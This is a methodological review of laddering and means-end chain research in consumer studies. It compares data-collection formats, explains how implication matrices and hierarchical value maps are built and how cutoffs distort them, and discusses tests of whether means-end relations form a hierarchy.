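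A larger comparison found the opposite. In *A comparison of three laddering techniques*, Russell, Busson and colleagues (2004) asked mothers how they choose breakfast for their children. They interviewed 49 mothers, gave 46 a paper questionnaire and had 45 use a computer. When the researchers left values out of the analysis, the computer produced the most ladders, followed by paper and then the interview. The interview produced the most links between levels of abstraction, followed by the computer and then paper. Both differences were statistically significant. The mothers mentioned much the same ideas in all three formats.

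The interviewed mothers gave fewer ladders than those who filled in a questionnaire but connected the levels more, while the interviewed students gave more ladders per person and reached values more often. Russell and colleagues explain their own result by memory. People have to recall their reasons in an interview but can recognise them on a questionnaire, which is easier and would account for the larger number of ladders. The Brazilian form had only empty boxes, so the students had to recall their reasons as in an interview, but without anyone to help them. If the memory explanation is right, "hard laddering" covers two different tasks, and a form with answers to choose from will give different results from a blank one.

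It also means that a longer list of ladders from a questionnaire isn't necessarily better. A mother who sees "keeps him full until lunch" among the options may pick it because it sounds sensible, though it has never influenced what she buys. But the memory explanation is an interpretation. The two tasks also differed in whether anybody was listening, and a mother who feels judged on how she feeds her children may give different answers to an interviewer than on a screen.

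Russell and colleagues found the map of values from the interviews hard to interpret, and they question whether interviews suit a researcher who wants a succinct picture of a complex food choice. Their concern about usefulness is fair, but even an accurate map would be complicated, because a mother may weigh nutrition, time, cost and what the child will eat. A researcher who prefers the questionnaire for its tidier map should check that the questionnaire isn't making people's reasons look simpler than they are.

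Among hard formats, the computer did better than paper on both counts in the three-way study, which is a reason to prefer it where respondents have access to one. The same group compared just these two formats in a separate article, Russell, Flight and colleagues (2004), *A comparison of paper-and-pencil and computerised methods of hard laddering*.

### Shortening the questionnaire

A form that allows several reasons at each step soon becomes long. One common layout has room for three attributes, up to three consequences of each attribute, and up to three reasons why each consequence matters. That makes 39 boxes and up to 27 ladders, each only three entries long. The marketing researchers Kaciak and Cullen identified which boxes a researcher could leave out.

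Most people don't have 27 ladders, and they fill the early boxes first. Kaciak and Cullen found that seven of the 27 possible ladders account for about 80% of those people actually produce. The short form keeps only these seven, which take 15 boxes. For each of the first two attributes, it keeps two reasons for the first consequence and one for the second. For the third attribute, it keeps one consequence and one reason. Adding five more ladders, for 22 boxes in all, raises the share captured to about 95%.

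A later analysis tested the short form against the answers of 421 smokers who had filled in the full version about cigarettes. They had given 1,828 ladders, a little over four each, with a maximum of eleven. The analysis concentrated on "prominent" ladders, which appeared on the map of the pooled answers and came from at least 5% of the smokers. Smokers gave a prominent ladder 1,222 times, and the 15-box form would have captured 1,072 of these, or 88%. The 22-box form would have missed only 24. The full form therefore adds little for a researcher who wants to know the main reasons in a large group.

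Another argument in the analysis is that a shorter form would improve the data because the ladders people give later are worse. The evidence for this is weak. Smokers gave the prominent ladders at an average position of 2.8 for the seven possible ladders that the short form keeps, and 6.3 for the fifteen that even the longer version drops. But the dropped boxes are at the end of each part of the form, so people naturally filled them in later. The evidence that later ladders are worse comes from older research, which suggests that the first five to eight features people think of matter most to what they buy. The analysis doesn't include a test of whether this was true of these smokers, such as a comparison of their early and late ladders with the brands they bought.

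There is some independent evidence that later ladders are less common. If the 80% figure held for the smokers too, about 73% of the ladders the short form would have caught were prominent, against about 41% of the rest. This could mean that people start to write down anything when they are running out of reasons, or equally that they give the obvious reasons first and the personal ones afterwards. A manufacturer who wants to know what most smokers think can ignore the late ladders either way, but a researcher looking for reasons nobody has thought of should be slower to cut them.

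The smokers' answers also depended on which occasion they had in mind, and the form didn't record this. A cigarette with the morning coffee may serve a different end from one late at night among friends. An interviewer can ask which occasion a smoker means, but the researcher has to plan that question in advance when using a form.

### Matching the format to the study

The choice depends mostly on whether the researcher already knows the likely answers. Kilwinger and van Dam repeat the advice to use soft laddering in exploratory studies with fewer than about 50 respondents, and followed it with 31 banana farmers in Uganda. They wanted to know how the farmers choose where to get planting material, and didn't have a list of likely reasons to print on a form. Even this small study needed five interviewers with two days of training.

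Once a researcher has such a list, more interviews are expensive and mostly confirm it, while a questionnaire can show how common each reason is. The formats therefore work well in sequence. Beckmann and Schrøder proposed an early version of this sequence in *Means End Chains Analysis Online*, with paper-and-pencil laddering in group sessions followed by an internet study with a large sample. The association pattern technique more or less requires a first stage of this kind, because the researcher has to know what headings to put in the tables.

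Even without an interviewer, the person who writes the form influences the answers by choosing the example, the number of boxes and any answers on offer. These choices affect every respondent in the same way, so a misleading example can shift the whole sample while the completed forms still look consistent. A clumsy interviewer spoils only some of the interviews, and a colleague who reads the transcripts may notice the problem.

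| Format | Sample size | Best suited to | Cost | Influence on answers | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open interview | Up to about 50 | Exploring which reasons people have | High: skilled interviewers, up to 75 minutes each, transcription | The interviewer chooses the probes, the branch and the stopping point | Polite or invented answers; values that appear because the interviewer kept asking |
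| Typed chat interview | About 20 to 50 | Exploring, with people who are hard to meet in person | Moderate: no travel or transcription | As in an open interview, but without face or voice | Polished answers; no respondents who dislike typing |
| Paper form with empty boxes | Hundreds | Counting common reasons, with some room for new ones | Low to collect, but harder to code | The author's example and the number of boxes | Ladders that stop at a consequence; vague entries; unusable forms |
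| Computer form | Hundreds or more | The same as paper, when respondents have a screen | Low after programming | The author's wording and any answers on offer | Plausible answers picked from a list; questions that continue when a person would have stopped |
| Association pattern technique | Hundreds or more | Confirming how common known links are, and comparing groups | Low per person, after earlier interviews to build the tables | The author's choice of rows and columns | Missing reasons; careless ticks; chains that no respondent had in mind |

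## Turning the answers into a map of values, and choosing the cutoff

Whichever format the researcher chose, the result is a set of ladders in respondents' own words. Marketers usually summarise them in a hierarchical value map, a diagram with attributes at the bottom, values at the top, and a line for every link that enough respondents made. To draw one, the researcher gives similar answers the same code, counts how often each code leads to another, keeps the links whose count reaches a minimum (the cutoff), and joins those links into chains.

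Reynolds and Gutman demonstrate the procedure on 67 hypothetical ladders about wine coolers, one per respondent. They print every ladder, so readers can check the map against the answers.

### Giving similar answers the same code

The researcher reads all the ladders, sorts the answers into attributes, consequences and values, then groups the answers at each level under summary codes. The wine-cooler answers fit into only 23 codes: seven attributes, twelve consequences and four values (accomplishment, family, belonging and self-esteem). Most studies end up with 30 to 50.

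Deciding how much a code should cover is difficult because narrow codes preserve what people said, but the cutoff then removes most of it. In the wine-cooler data, "avoid negatives of alcohol" covers not getting too drunk, too tired or numb, and not saying dumb things. Five respondents link this code directly to socialising. If the researcher had used four separate codes, at most one of their links to socialising could have reached the cutoff of 4, and quite possibly none would have.

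Broad codes pass the cutoff because they group different answers together. One of the men in the sample interviews doesn't want to fall asleep before he has talked to his wife, and another doesn't want to make a fool of himself at a party. Both answers fit "avoid negatives of alcohol", although one man is thinking of his marriage and the other of his friends. A broad code also combines ladders that start from different attributes and lead to different values. Once the researcher has pooled them, nobody can tell which attribute led to which value.

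Some answers fit none of the codes. The man who drinks coolers after work said he liked the full-bodied taste, but none of the 23 codes covers taste in that sense. His ladder fits on the map only through "less alcohol" or "filling". It can also be unclear which level an answer belongs to. Reynolds and Gutman list "filling" among the consequences, but count it as a physical attribute when they tabulate which attributes lead to which values.

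The usual safeguard is to have several people code the same answers. In the study of Ugandan banana farmers, two researchers coded independently and went back to the transcripts when they disagreed. This catches careless coding, but it can't show whether the codes are too broad or too narrow, because two coders who put every remark about taste under a single code will agree almost perfectly.

### Coding and condensing

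Kilwinger and van Dam distinguish coding from condensing, which researchers often confuse. Coding means putting different wordings of one idea under one label. If one farmer says that a plant "will generate a higher yield" and another says that it "will increase the production", both answers become "increase yield". Condensing means putting different ideas under a wider heading, such as merging "improved cultivar" and "traditional cultivar" into "cultivar type".

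A paper by Klaus Grunert and colleagues treats two kinds of merging as coding. "Tastes great" and "excellent taste" become "good taste", and then "good taste" and "bad taste" become "taste". The second merger removes the direction of the preference, so a map with a line from "taste" to "enjoyment" doesn't show which taste people enjoy. Merging also moves an answer to a wider category, as from "dachshund" to "dog", rather than to a consequence.

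Grunert and colleagues argue that each round of condensing loses information. Kilwinger and van Dam tested this on their own data by drawing the map twice, first with separate codes for traditional and improved cultivars, then with the two merged into "cultivar type". With separate codes, the map showed that farmers prefer traditional cultivars for their good taste and long lifespan, and improved ones for their big bunches. Merging the codes removed these reasons but added links from "cultivar type" to disease resistance and to adaptability to the environment. The farmers disagreed about which type resists disease better, so presumably neither type was linked to disease resistance often enough to reach the cutoff alone, but the two together were.

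The condensed map can help a researcher who wants to know what farmers consider when they choose a plant. A nursery deciding which plants to stock needs the map that keeps opposites separate, because "cultivar type matters for disease resistance" doesn't help it choose between two types. If the researcher condenses only some pairs of opposites, the map will mix general statements like this one with statements about specific types.

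Even a narrow code can mislead about which direction people prefer. Farmers called the same large farm "far away" when they compared it with a neighbour and "close by" when they compared it with a nursery. A farmer who prefers "close by" may want a comfortable distance rather than the shortest one.

### Counting the links

The researcher then breaks each ladder into pairs. One wine-cooler ladder, written from left to right, is:

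filling → consume less → avoid negatives of alcohol → socialise → belonging

Neighbouring answers form a direct link, such as "filling" and "consume less". Two answers with others between them, such as "filling" and "belonging", form an indirect link. A ladder with $n$ entries contains

$$n-1 \text{ direct links and } \frac{(n-1)(n-2)}{2} \text{ indirect links,}$$

so this one has four direct links and six indirect ones. Indirect links matter because people may get from one idea to another by many routes, none of them common. Counting them also gives long ladders more weight. A ladder of six entries contributes fifteen pairs and a ladder of three contributes only three, so a respondent whose interviewer kept probing has more influence on the totals.

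The counts go into the implication matrix, a square table with every code as both a row and a column. Each cell holds the number of times the row's code leads to the column's code. Here are the cells for six of the 23 wine-cooler codes, with direct links before the plus sign and indirect links after it:

| From ↓ to → | Refreshing | Thirst-quenching | Reward | Impress others | Belonging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
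| Carbonation | 10 + 0 | 4 + 6 | 0 + 14 | 0 + 4 | 0 + 0 |
| Refreshing | | 10 + 0 | 5 + 10 | 0 + 6 | 0 + 5 |
| Thirst-quenching | | | 14 + 0 | 0 + 8 | 0 + 4 |
| Reward | | | | 11 + 0 | 0 + 6 |
| Impress others | | | | | 10 + 0 |

Ten respondents went straight from carbonation to refreshing. Four went straight from carbonation to thirst-quenching, and another six got there with something in between.

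### Joining the links into chains

To build the map, Reynolds and Gutman choose a cutoff of 4 and start in the first row, which belongs to carbonation. The first count that reaches the cutoff is the 10 under "refreshing", so they draw that link and move to the row for refreshing. There they find the 10 under "thirst-quenching" and move to that row, and so on until they reach a value. This produces the chain

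carbonation → refreshing → thirst-quenching → reward → impress others → belonging

with direct counts of 10, 10, 14, 11 and 10. They then go back through the same rows for branches. "Reward" also leads to accomplishment (8 direct links), and "impress others" also leads to self-esteem (9). When they have used up the carbonation row, they do the same for "crisp", "expensive" and the other attributes.

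The rest takes judgement. The four respondents who went straight from carbonation to thirst-quenching would justify a line of their own, but Reynolds and Gutman fold them into the chain that passes through "refreshing", which they had not mentioned. The fancy label and the bottle shape each have only two direct links to "more feminine", but two indirect links bring each total to four, so both get a line. Researchers should also avoid crossing lines "at all costs", since crossings make a map hard to read. This is sensible, but it means the layout can affect which links a reader sees.

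The map also includes connections that fall below its cutoff. It shows the route from the smaller bottle through avoiding waste to family life, although the matrix has only three links for the first step and two for the second. Without this exception, the smaller bottle would have no path to a value, and the map would leave out the man in charge of the family budget.

### A chain that nobody gave

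Every link in the carbonation chain has a count of at least 10, well above the cutoff. But the top right cell of the table is zero, which means no respondent who started from carbonation ended at belonging. Of the 15 ladders that start from carbonation, six end at accomplishment, four end at self-esteem, and five stop before reaching a value.

The raw ladders show how a chain with no support came to look strong. For each link, the right-hand column below gives the number of respondents who had started from carbonation.

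| Direct link | All ladders | Ladders that start from carbonation |
|---|---|---|
| Carbonation → refreshing | 10 | 10 |
| Refreshing → thirst-quenching | 10 | 6 |
| Thirst-quenching → reward | 14 | 10 |
| Reward → impress others | 11 | 4 |
| Impress others → belonging | 10 | 0 |

None of the ten people who connect impressing others with belonging started from carbonation. Five started from the high price, four from crispness and one from the fancy label. The chain from carbonation to belonging therefore joins lower links from people who started from carbonation to upper links from other people.

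The neighbouring attribute, "crisp", has the opposite problem. It shares the path through "refreshing", so the map connects it to accomplishment, self-esteem and belonging, but all seven respondents who started from "crisp" ended at belonging. Of the six possible pairings of carbonation or "crisp" with these three values, three occur in no ladder.

Reynolds and Gutman acknowledge that a chain can appear on the map even if nobody gave it in full, and they describe the result for "crisp" as an artefact of how they build the map. They don't mention carbonation and belonging. In discussing "reward → impress others → self-esteem", they say that they wouldn't call a chain strong unless its lower end also led to its upper end in people's ladders. "Reward" does lead to self-esteem six times, once directly and five times indirectly. The carbonation chain fails this test because carbonation never leads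 to belonging.

A chain can pass this test even if few ladders contain all of it. They single out "quality → reward → impress others → belonging" for its many links. Nine of the 67 ladders contain both quality and belonging, but only two contain all four ideas in that order. The other seven connect quality to belonging in some other way.

An advertiser who promises belonging to people who like carbonation is relying on a connection that no respondent made. The connection may still exist, because each respondent contributed only one ladder. A man who likes the bubbles and wants to impress his friends may well care about belonging, and he might have said so if the interviewer had asked once more. That is a reason to go back and ask him before basing an advertisement on the carbonation chain.

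The usual measure of a map's quality is the percentage of links in the ladders that the map accounts for. Reynolds and Gutman report that their map accounts for 94.5% of all the direct and indirect links in the 67 ladders. The percentage falls when a map omits links that people made, but not when it contains routes that nobody took. A researcher could raise it to 100% by drawing every link, which would create many more such routes.

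### What the cutoff removes

The wine-cooler data are unusually tidy. Kilwinger and van Dam had data from 31 farmers, who on average each named seven attributes and gave sixteen ladders. Coding reduced their answers to 40 attributes, 23 consequences and 25 values, or 88 codes in all. These allow 7,656 different direct links, counting each direction separately. The farmers made 420 of these links, and 47% of those occurred only once.

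A map with 420 lines is unreadable, so the researcher has to choose a cutoff for which links to show. The result depends on whether the researcher counts mentions or respondents. A farmer who repeats a link in three ladders adds three to the count of mentions but only one to the count of respondents.

| Cutoff | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links left when counting mentions | 420 | 222 | 144 | 109 | 75 | 53 | 42 |
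| As a share of all 420 | 100% | 53% | 34% | 26% | 18% | 13% | 10% |
| Links left when counting respondents | 420 | 168 | 90 | 51 | 33 | 24 | 18 |
| As a share of all 420 | 100% | 40% | 21% | 12% | 8% | 6% | 4% |

Neither count has a natural cutoff. Kilwinger and van Dam chose cutoffs of 6 mentions and 4 respondents because each leaves about fifty links, which is about as many as a reader can follow.

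They remark that their map retains a low share of the links. Reynolds and Gutman wrote that a cutoff of 4, with 50 respondents and 125 ladders, typically accounts for as many as two-thirds of all relations, whereas the same cutoff leaves only 26% of the farmers' links even when the researcher counts mentions. But the two figures probably measure different things. The 26% is a share of distinct links, so a link mentioned once counts as much as a link mentioned thirty times. The two-thirds appears to be a share of all mentions, like the 94.5% for wine coolers. The table implies that the 109 links above the cutoff account for at least 57% of the farmers' direct mentions, which is not far from two-thirds. Researchers who report a percentage should therefore state whether it is a share of distinct links or of mentions.

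The cutoff also makes chance differences look like differences between groups. Suppose that one in ten Ugandan banana farmers would mention a certain link. In a sample of 31, the link would reach a cutoff of four respondents about 38% of the time. If two teams each interviewed 31 farmers from the same district, they would disagree about whether to draw this link nearly half the time, even though the groups didn't differ. A link that one in five farmers would mention would appear on the map about 89% of the time. A missing line is therefore weak evidence that a group doesn't make the connection, especially when comparing two maps.

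### Counting mentions or respondents

The two farmer maps are almost the same size, but they contain different things.

| | All codes | On the map when counting mentions (cutoff 6) | On the map when counting respondents (cutoff 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 40 | 10 | 15 |
| Consequences | 23 | 21 | 20 |
| Values | 25 | 15 | 6 |
| Direct links | 420 | 53 | 51 |

The farmers' choice of planting material appears to serve fifteen values on the first map but six on the second.

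The difference comes mostly from ladders that converge. Suppose a farmer says that disease resistance, big bunches and a long lifespan all increase his yield, and that a higher yield brings in money for his children's education. His three ladders share the same upper half. If the researcher counts mentions, the farmer adds three to the count for the link between money and education, but only one for each link at the bottom. Counting mentions therefore favours the top of the map, where the values are. In the Ugandan data, 54 links were mentioned more than once, but each by only one farmer. A farmer with sixteen ladders could in principle bring a link above a cutoff of 6 on his own.

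The number of value codes also affects which values appear on the map. The wine-cooler data have four values for 67 people, while the Ugandan study has 25 for 31. With that many narrow codes, few values will have a link that four farmers mentioned. Some of the nineteen values missing from the second map might reappear if the researchers merged them, so their absence doesn't mean the farmers had little in common.

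Kilwinger and van Dam don't name a best method. They recommend counting respondents, with little condensing, for studies of how people evaluate a product, and counting mentions, with more condensing, for studies of why they value it. The first recommendation is easy to accept, but the second is more doubtful, because a value can reach the map when a few people repeat it often, and readers will naturally assume that many people hold it. They argue that counting mentions suits research into individuals, but a pooled map is a poor tool for that with either count, and it would be better to print some individual ladders.

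Using the same cutoff for both counts doesn't solve the problem. A cutoff of 6 leaves only 24 links in the map based on respondent counts, and several of its chains start or end at a consequence. A cutoff of 4 leaves 109 links in the map based on mention counts.

Researchers may not know which count they are using, because it often depends on the software. Borgardt's (2020) review of 157 articles, *Means-End Chain Theory*, found three programs in common use. LADDERMAP counts each link once per respondent. LadderUX counts every mention. MECAnalyst offers both, and its manual recommends counting once per respondent in normal use, so that talkative respondents don't bias the results. With a cutoff of 4, the same Ugandan ladders would yield 51 links if each link were counted once per respondent, and 109 if every mention were counted. Kilwinger and van Dam found that the vast majority of papers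 don't explain how they counted, even when they name the program.

Counting by hand is slow, as CGIAR's manual for data analysis points out, so software is hard to avoid. A spreadsheet at least lets researchers inspect the intermediate steps. Wageningen University's *MECAnalysisTool* (2022) works in Excel, produces a summary and a matrix, and prepares output for a separate program that draws the map.

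### Alternatives to a single cutoff

The simplest remedy is to draw the map at several cutoffs. Reynolds and Gutman suggest trying cutoffs from about 3 to 5 for a sample of 50 to 60 people, and choosing the map that seems most informative and stable. On their own map, at least six links have a total count of exactly 4, including those from "crisp" to "refreshing" and from "sophisticated image" to "impress others". (Their text gives the second of these a count of 11, but the matrix has 4.) All six would disappear at a cutoff of 5, and a reader who sees only one version can't know this. Comparing versions is useful, but a researcher looking for the most informative map may pick the one with the best story. It is safer to publish the neighbouring maps too, or to print the count beside each line.

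Larger samples need a higher cutoff. Some researchers set it at 5 to 10% of respondents, or 21 to 42 people in a study of 421. This makes studies of different sizes easier to compare, but choosing 5% is as arbitrary as choosing 4.

A researcher can also use the share of links on the map as a guide, lowering the cutoff step by step and stopping when each new line adds little to that share. In the farmers' data, lowering the cutoff from 6 to 5 adds 22 lines and 110 mentions, while lowering it from 2 to 1 adds 198 lines with one mention each. This helps keep the map small, but as the 94.5% figure shows, a map with a high share can still contain chains that nobody gave.

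Leppard, Russell and Cox proposed a ranking method for constructing the maps, one of the alternatives that Kilwinger and van Dam cite. The simplest kind of ranking would draw the strongest upward link from each idea, whatever its count. The smaller wine-cooler bottle would then keep its link to avoiding waste without an exception to the cutoff. But a link with two mentions would get a line just as a link with fourteen does. Ranking also can't fix the carbonation chain. Following the largest direct count upwards from carbonation produces exactly the chain to belonging that nobody gave. The real ladders from carbonation to accomplishment disappear, because "reward" leads to "impress others" eleven times and to accomplishment only eight.

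Counting whole ladders would expose the false chain. The matrix stores only pairs, so it can't show whether the same person made two successive links. A summary ladder matrix counts combinations of an attribute, a consequence and a value that occur together in one person's answers. Carbonation, reward and belonging would have a count of zero. The summary ladder matrix suits questionnaires that produce ladders of exactly three entries, and is harder to apply to interviews in which ladders vary in length. *Analysis of Means-End Structures Emerging from Abbreviated Hard Laddering Interviews* combines it with correspondence analysis, a technique that looks for the main patterns in a table of counts, to find which common ladders contribute most to the overall structure.

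Chou and Wong doubt that a researcher's subjective reading of a map is valid, so in *Unravelling concealed cognitive structures* they convert the map's data into generalised linear models, a family of statistical models that includes ordinary regression and versions for counts. A model can give a margin of error for a link, which the map doesn't show. But the model starts from the same codes as the map, so it can't recover a difference that the coder has already removed.

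Borgardt's *Conventional and Extended Versions of Means-End-Chain Theory* lists more methods, including factor analysis, cluster analysis, structural equation models and social network analysis. It describes cluster analysis as a way to group similar attributes, consequences and values. For the carbonation problem, it would make more sense to group the respondents and draw a map for each group, so that people who want accomplishment no longer share a map with people who want to belong. Each map would draw on fewer people, though, so its counts would be less reliable. Network analysis doesn't assume that every link runs from bottom to top, which helps when two ideas are each a means to the other.

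For most studies, a simple check would help more than a new technique. Before interpreting a chain, the researcher can count how many respondents gave both its first and last elements, and how many gave the whole chain. A spreadsheet is enough for this, and the check would have quickly revealed the problem with the carbonation chain.

### What a report has to disclose

Kilwinger and van Dam had trouble comparing their results with earlier ones because many studies leave out basic figures. A reader who is to judge a map needs at least the following:

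- the number of respondents and ladders, and how many ladders reached a value;
- the list of codes, with a few original answers under each, the coders' rate of agreement, and any codes that merge opposites;
- whether the counts refer to mentions or respondents, whether they include indirect links, and which program and settings produced them;
- the cutoff, the links that the researcher drew in spite of it, and what the map would look like one step higher and lower;
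- the share of distinct links and the share of mentions that the map retains;
- for every chain that the text interprets, the number of respondents who gave it from end to end.

Publishing the coded ladders themselves, with personal details removed, would be better still. Readers could use them to recount the links, try another cutoff and look for respondents who gave a particular chain. The ladders take up little space (the 67 wine-cooler ladders fit on about two pages).

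## Testing whether the answers form a hierarchy

Almost every line on a hierarchical value map runs upwards. Cohen and Warlop raise a well-known objection to reading this as evidence of how people's reasons are arranged, in *A Motivational Perspective on Means-End Chains* (1995, published as a book chapter in 2001). As van Rekom and Wierenga report it, the interviewer pushes respondents up a hierarchy to find out which ideas stand above which. Because the questions only lead upwards, the answers will form a hierarchy even if people's reasons don't.

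Pooling answers from many people makes the problem harder to see. If interviewers laddered thirty people who each wanted fitness for the sake of confidence and confidence for the sake of fitness, and always started from fitness, every link in the implication matrix would point from fitness to confidence, although none of the thirty puts either one above the other.

### Links that point downwards

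The question is biased towards upward links, so any downward links in ordinary laddering data deserve attention. Van Rekom and Wierenga collect several from other people's studies. Respondents in a study of recycling said that avoiding landfills saves the environment, and also that saving the environment avoids landfills. A study of services produced a loop in which the right clothing, feeling good and reducing uncertainty each led to the next.

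The most instructive case is a study whose results look hierarchical. Pieters, Baumgartner and Allen (1995), in *A means-end chain approach to consumer goal structures*, asked 51 marketing students why they would want to lose weight. The students filled in a form with four rows of three boxes, and coders sorted the answers into twelve goals. Pieters and colleagues then ranked the goals by what they call abstractness:

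$$\text{abstractness} = \frac{\text{links in which the goal is the end}}{\text{all links that involve the goal}}$$

Getting slimmer scored 0.08 and happiness 0.89. With the goals ordered by score, far more links pointed up than down, and Pieters and colleagues concluded that the structure was "strongly hierarchical". Their chi-square of 80.08 on 192 direct links corresponds to 158 pointing up and 34 pointing down.

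This test is biased towards finding a hierarchy in two ways. First, the ranking is built from the same links it is supposed to explain. Ranking goals by how often they serve as ends would make a little over half the links point up even if their directions were random, though far fewer than 158 out of 192. Second, when a student went from one goal to another and then back to the first, Pieters and colleagues deleted the return. Each ladder had only three boxes, so this was the only kind of loop possible, and deleting it meant that no single ladder in their data could contain a loop.

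Some loops still remained because the analysis pools different ladders. Van Rekom and Wierenga point to one between self-esteem, confidence and achievement. They also found that links from self-esteem to physical appearance were almost as common as links the other way. Self-esteem, the terminal value on the snack ladder, had an abstractness of only 0.53, so it served as a means nearly as often as an end.

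However, a loop in pooled data doesn't show that any one person's reasons are circular. One student may think that looking good raises her self-esteem, while another thinks that people with self-esteem take care of their looks. Each view is ordered, and the loop appears only when a researcher combines them. To find out whether one person holds both views, the researcher has to ask that person about both directions.

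### Asking about every pair in both directions

Van Rekom and Wierenga did this in two studies. For the first, an interviewer laddered twenty Dutch students about their preferred employers, starting from their reasons for ranking one organisation above another. The researchers took the eleven ideas the students had most often named as ends, such as "feel fine", "learn something" and "get far in your career", and put them in a questionnaire.

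The questionnaire went by post to a thousand students, and 136 completed the relevant part. It covered eleven ideas, which make 55 pairs, and students judged each pair once in each direction. For example, they said whether learning something was a means to satisfaction and, in a separate place, whether satisfaction was a means to learning something. Unlike the association pattern technique, the questionnaire listed every idea as both a row and a column, so a student could link two ideas in both directions, which is called a mutual link.

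A raw count of mutual links is hard to interpret, because someone who agrees with nearly everything will have many. Van Rekom and Wierenga therefore compare each student's count with the count expected by chance. One student, respondent R, accepted 43 of the 110 possible links, which gave him 10 mutual links and 23 one-way links and left 22 pairs unconnected. A program then generated 10,000 random tables, keeping fixed how many other ideas R thought each idea led to and how many he thought led to it. The random tables had 8.84 mutual links on average, and about 27% of them had ten or more. R had slightly more mutual links than expected by chance, but one person's answers aren't enough to rule chance out. If his reasons had formed a hierarchy, he should have had clearly fewer than 8.84.

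They also estimate how strongly each person leans towards symmetry, with a parameter $\rho$ taken from the study of social networks. Writing $X_{ij}=1$ when a person accepts that idea $i$ is a means to idea $j$,

$$e^{\rho} = \frac{P(X_{ij}=1 \mid X_{ji}=1)\,/\,P(X_{ij}=0 \mid X_{ji}=1)}{P(X_{ij}=1 \mid X_{ji}=0)\,/\,P(X_{ij}=0 \mid X_{ji}=0)}$$

This odds ratio compares the odds that the person accepts a link when she has accepted its reverse with the odds when she has rejected the reverse. A positive $\rho$ means that she tends to accept both directions or reject both, and a negative $\rho$ means that accepting one makes her less likely to accept the other, as it should in a hierarchy.

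Among the 126 students for whom the program could estimate it, $\rho$ averaged 1.20, which means that the odds of accepting a link were about 3.3 times as large when the student accepted its reverse. Van Rekom and Wierenga mistakenly describe this as a 3.3-fold increase in probability. At that average, a student who accepts half of the links whose reverse she rejects would accept about 77% of those whose reverse she accepts. Of the 126 students, 70 leaned towards symmetry, 45 leaned towards asymmetry, and 11 had an estimate of exactly zero.

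The researchers turned each student's comparison with chance into a $z$-score, added up the scores and divided by the square root of the number of students. For the 121 students, this gave $Z = 3.22$, which would occur by chance in about one in a thousand studies if people had no tendency either way. But this $Z$ is the combined effect of many small tendencies, as the average $z$ per student was only about 0.29. Ten students had significantly more mutual links than chance at the 5% level, compared with about six expected by luck.

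The second study repeated the procedure at a Dutch software company. The researchers held laddering interviews with 25 employees about what they did at work, then chose 24 ideas from the upper half of the resulting map. Judging every pair would have taken 552 questions, so they split the ideas over three questionnaires, with eight ideas in each. Of 248 employees, 146 replied.

| | Students | Software house, version 1 | Software house, version 2 | Software house, version 3 |
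|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 11 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| People in the pooled test | 121 | 44 | 47 | 43 |
| Reported correlation between opposite cells | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Mean $\rho$ | 1.20 | 1.56 | 1.88 | 2.30 |
| As an odds ratio | 3.3 | 4.8 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| Pooled $Z$ | 3.22 | 2.18 | 2.70 | 4.62 |

The best reason to believe the result is that all four groups lean the same way. The third version, which leaned most strongly, included "enjoy your work", "be creative" and "reach your goal", and each of these could plausibly help the others.

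### What the test leaves out

The correlation of 0.28 reported for the students doesn't match the published data. It is supposed to show that when many students accept a link, many also accept its reverse. Van Rekom and Wierenga print the share of students who accepted each of the 110 links, and those shares give a correlation of only about 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. The individual analysis doesn't depend on this figure. Even the lower correlation is evidence against a strict hierarchy, which would make it strongly negative.

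A more serious worry is that the students agreed so readily. On average they accepted 74% of the links, and for 40 of the 55 pairs a majority accepted the link in each direction. The random tables correct for general agreeableness, since they contain as many links as the student's own, but they can't correct for a student who ticks any two ideas that seem related. Being motivated and performing properly are obviously related, and a student working through 110 boxes may not stop to ask which one leads to the other. In that case the questionnaire measured association, and the students might have given one-way answers to a more careful question.

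The test also leaves out much of the evidence that would favour a hierarchy. In a hierarchy, low ideas lead to many others and high ideas receive links from many others. But the random tables keep the number of links to and from each idea fixed, so a hierarchy that shows up in those numbers can't affect the result. Someone with a perfect hierarchy, in which every lower idea leads to every higher one and never the reverse, would drop out of the test, because only one table fits those numbers and the program has nothing to compare it with. Fifteen students did drop out for this reason, but they averaged 47 mutual links, so most of them had agreed with nearly everything.

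The printed percentages do show some direction. "Learn something" was more often a means than an end in all ten of its pairs. For instance, 93% of the students said that learning leads to satisfaction, but only 38% said that satisfaction leads to learning. "Feel fine" was more often the end in all ten of its pairs. So the students put learning at the bottom and feeling fine at the top, but they also saw many links that run both ways.

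Both studies drew their ideas from the ends people had named or from the upper half of a map, so neither tested whether a value can be a means to an attribute, such as the size of the company. Van Rekom and Wierenga cite another researcher's example of this, a buyer who wants a prestigious brand of furniture because the brand guarantees a nice colour of wood. Such cases are probably rarer than mutual links between motivation and satisfaction.

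Van Rekom and Wierenga don't claim that means–end relations never have a direction. They compare these relations with similarity, which should be the same in both directions but which people don't judge that way. When Amos Tversky gave 69 people the sentences "North Korea is similar to Red China" and "Red China is similar to North Korea", 66 preferred the first. Van Rekom and Wierenga reason that if a symmetrical relation can seem one-sided, a one-sided relation may seem partly symmetrical. The analogy makes their result less strange but isn't evidence for it. Their later journal article, *On the hierarchical nature of means-end relationships in laddering data* (2007), again reports symmetry in two studies. It concludes, about as strongly as the evidence allows, that means–end relations are "not necessarily hierarchical" and that researchers should test for a hierarchy each time they use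 the method.

### Hinkle's grids, analysed again

Personal construct psychologists had the data for a similar test from the start. Hinkle's implications grid recorded, for every pair of constructs, whether each implied the other. Hinkle noted that in a hierarchy, if A implies B and B implies C, then A must also imply C. He never checked whether his grids met this requirement, although he printed all 28 of them in an appendix. In 1990 Caputi, Breiger and Pattison published a technique for modelling such grids with the requirement built in, and Bell and colleagues applied it to Hinkle's data in 2016.

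Bell and colleagues compared the average number of laddered constructs that an original construct implied with the average number of original constructs that a laddered construct implied. In Hinkle's scheme, the implied construct is the higher one, so the first average should have been larger if asking why had led people upwards. They found no difference between the two.

Hinkle may still be right that laddered constructs have more implications than the ones people started with. A construct can have many implications because it is high in a hierarchy or because it is central, with links in all directions. Hinkle assumed the first explanation, but the re-analysis supports the second.

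With 28 people, the study could have missed a small difference. A marketer might also reply that these grids concern a different relation. The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology reports Ryle's view that in Hinkle's procedures, "higher" means "more general". But means–end theory took its why-question from this tradition, and in the first data collected with that question, asking it apparently did not lead upwards.

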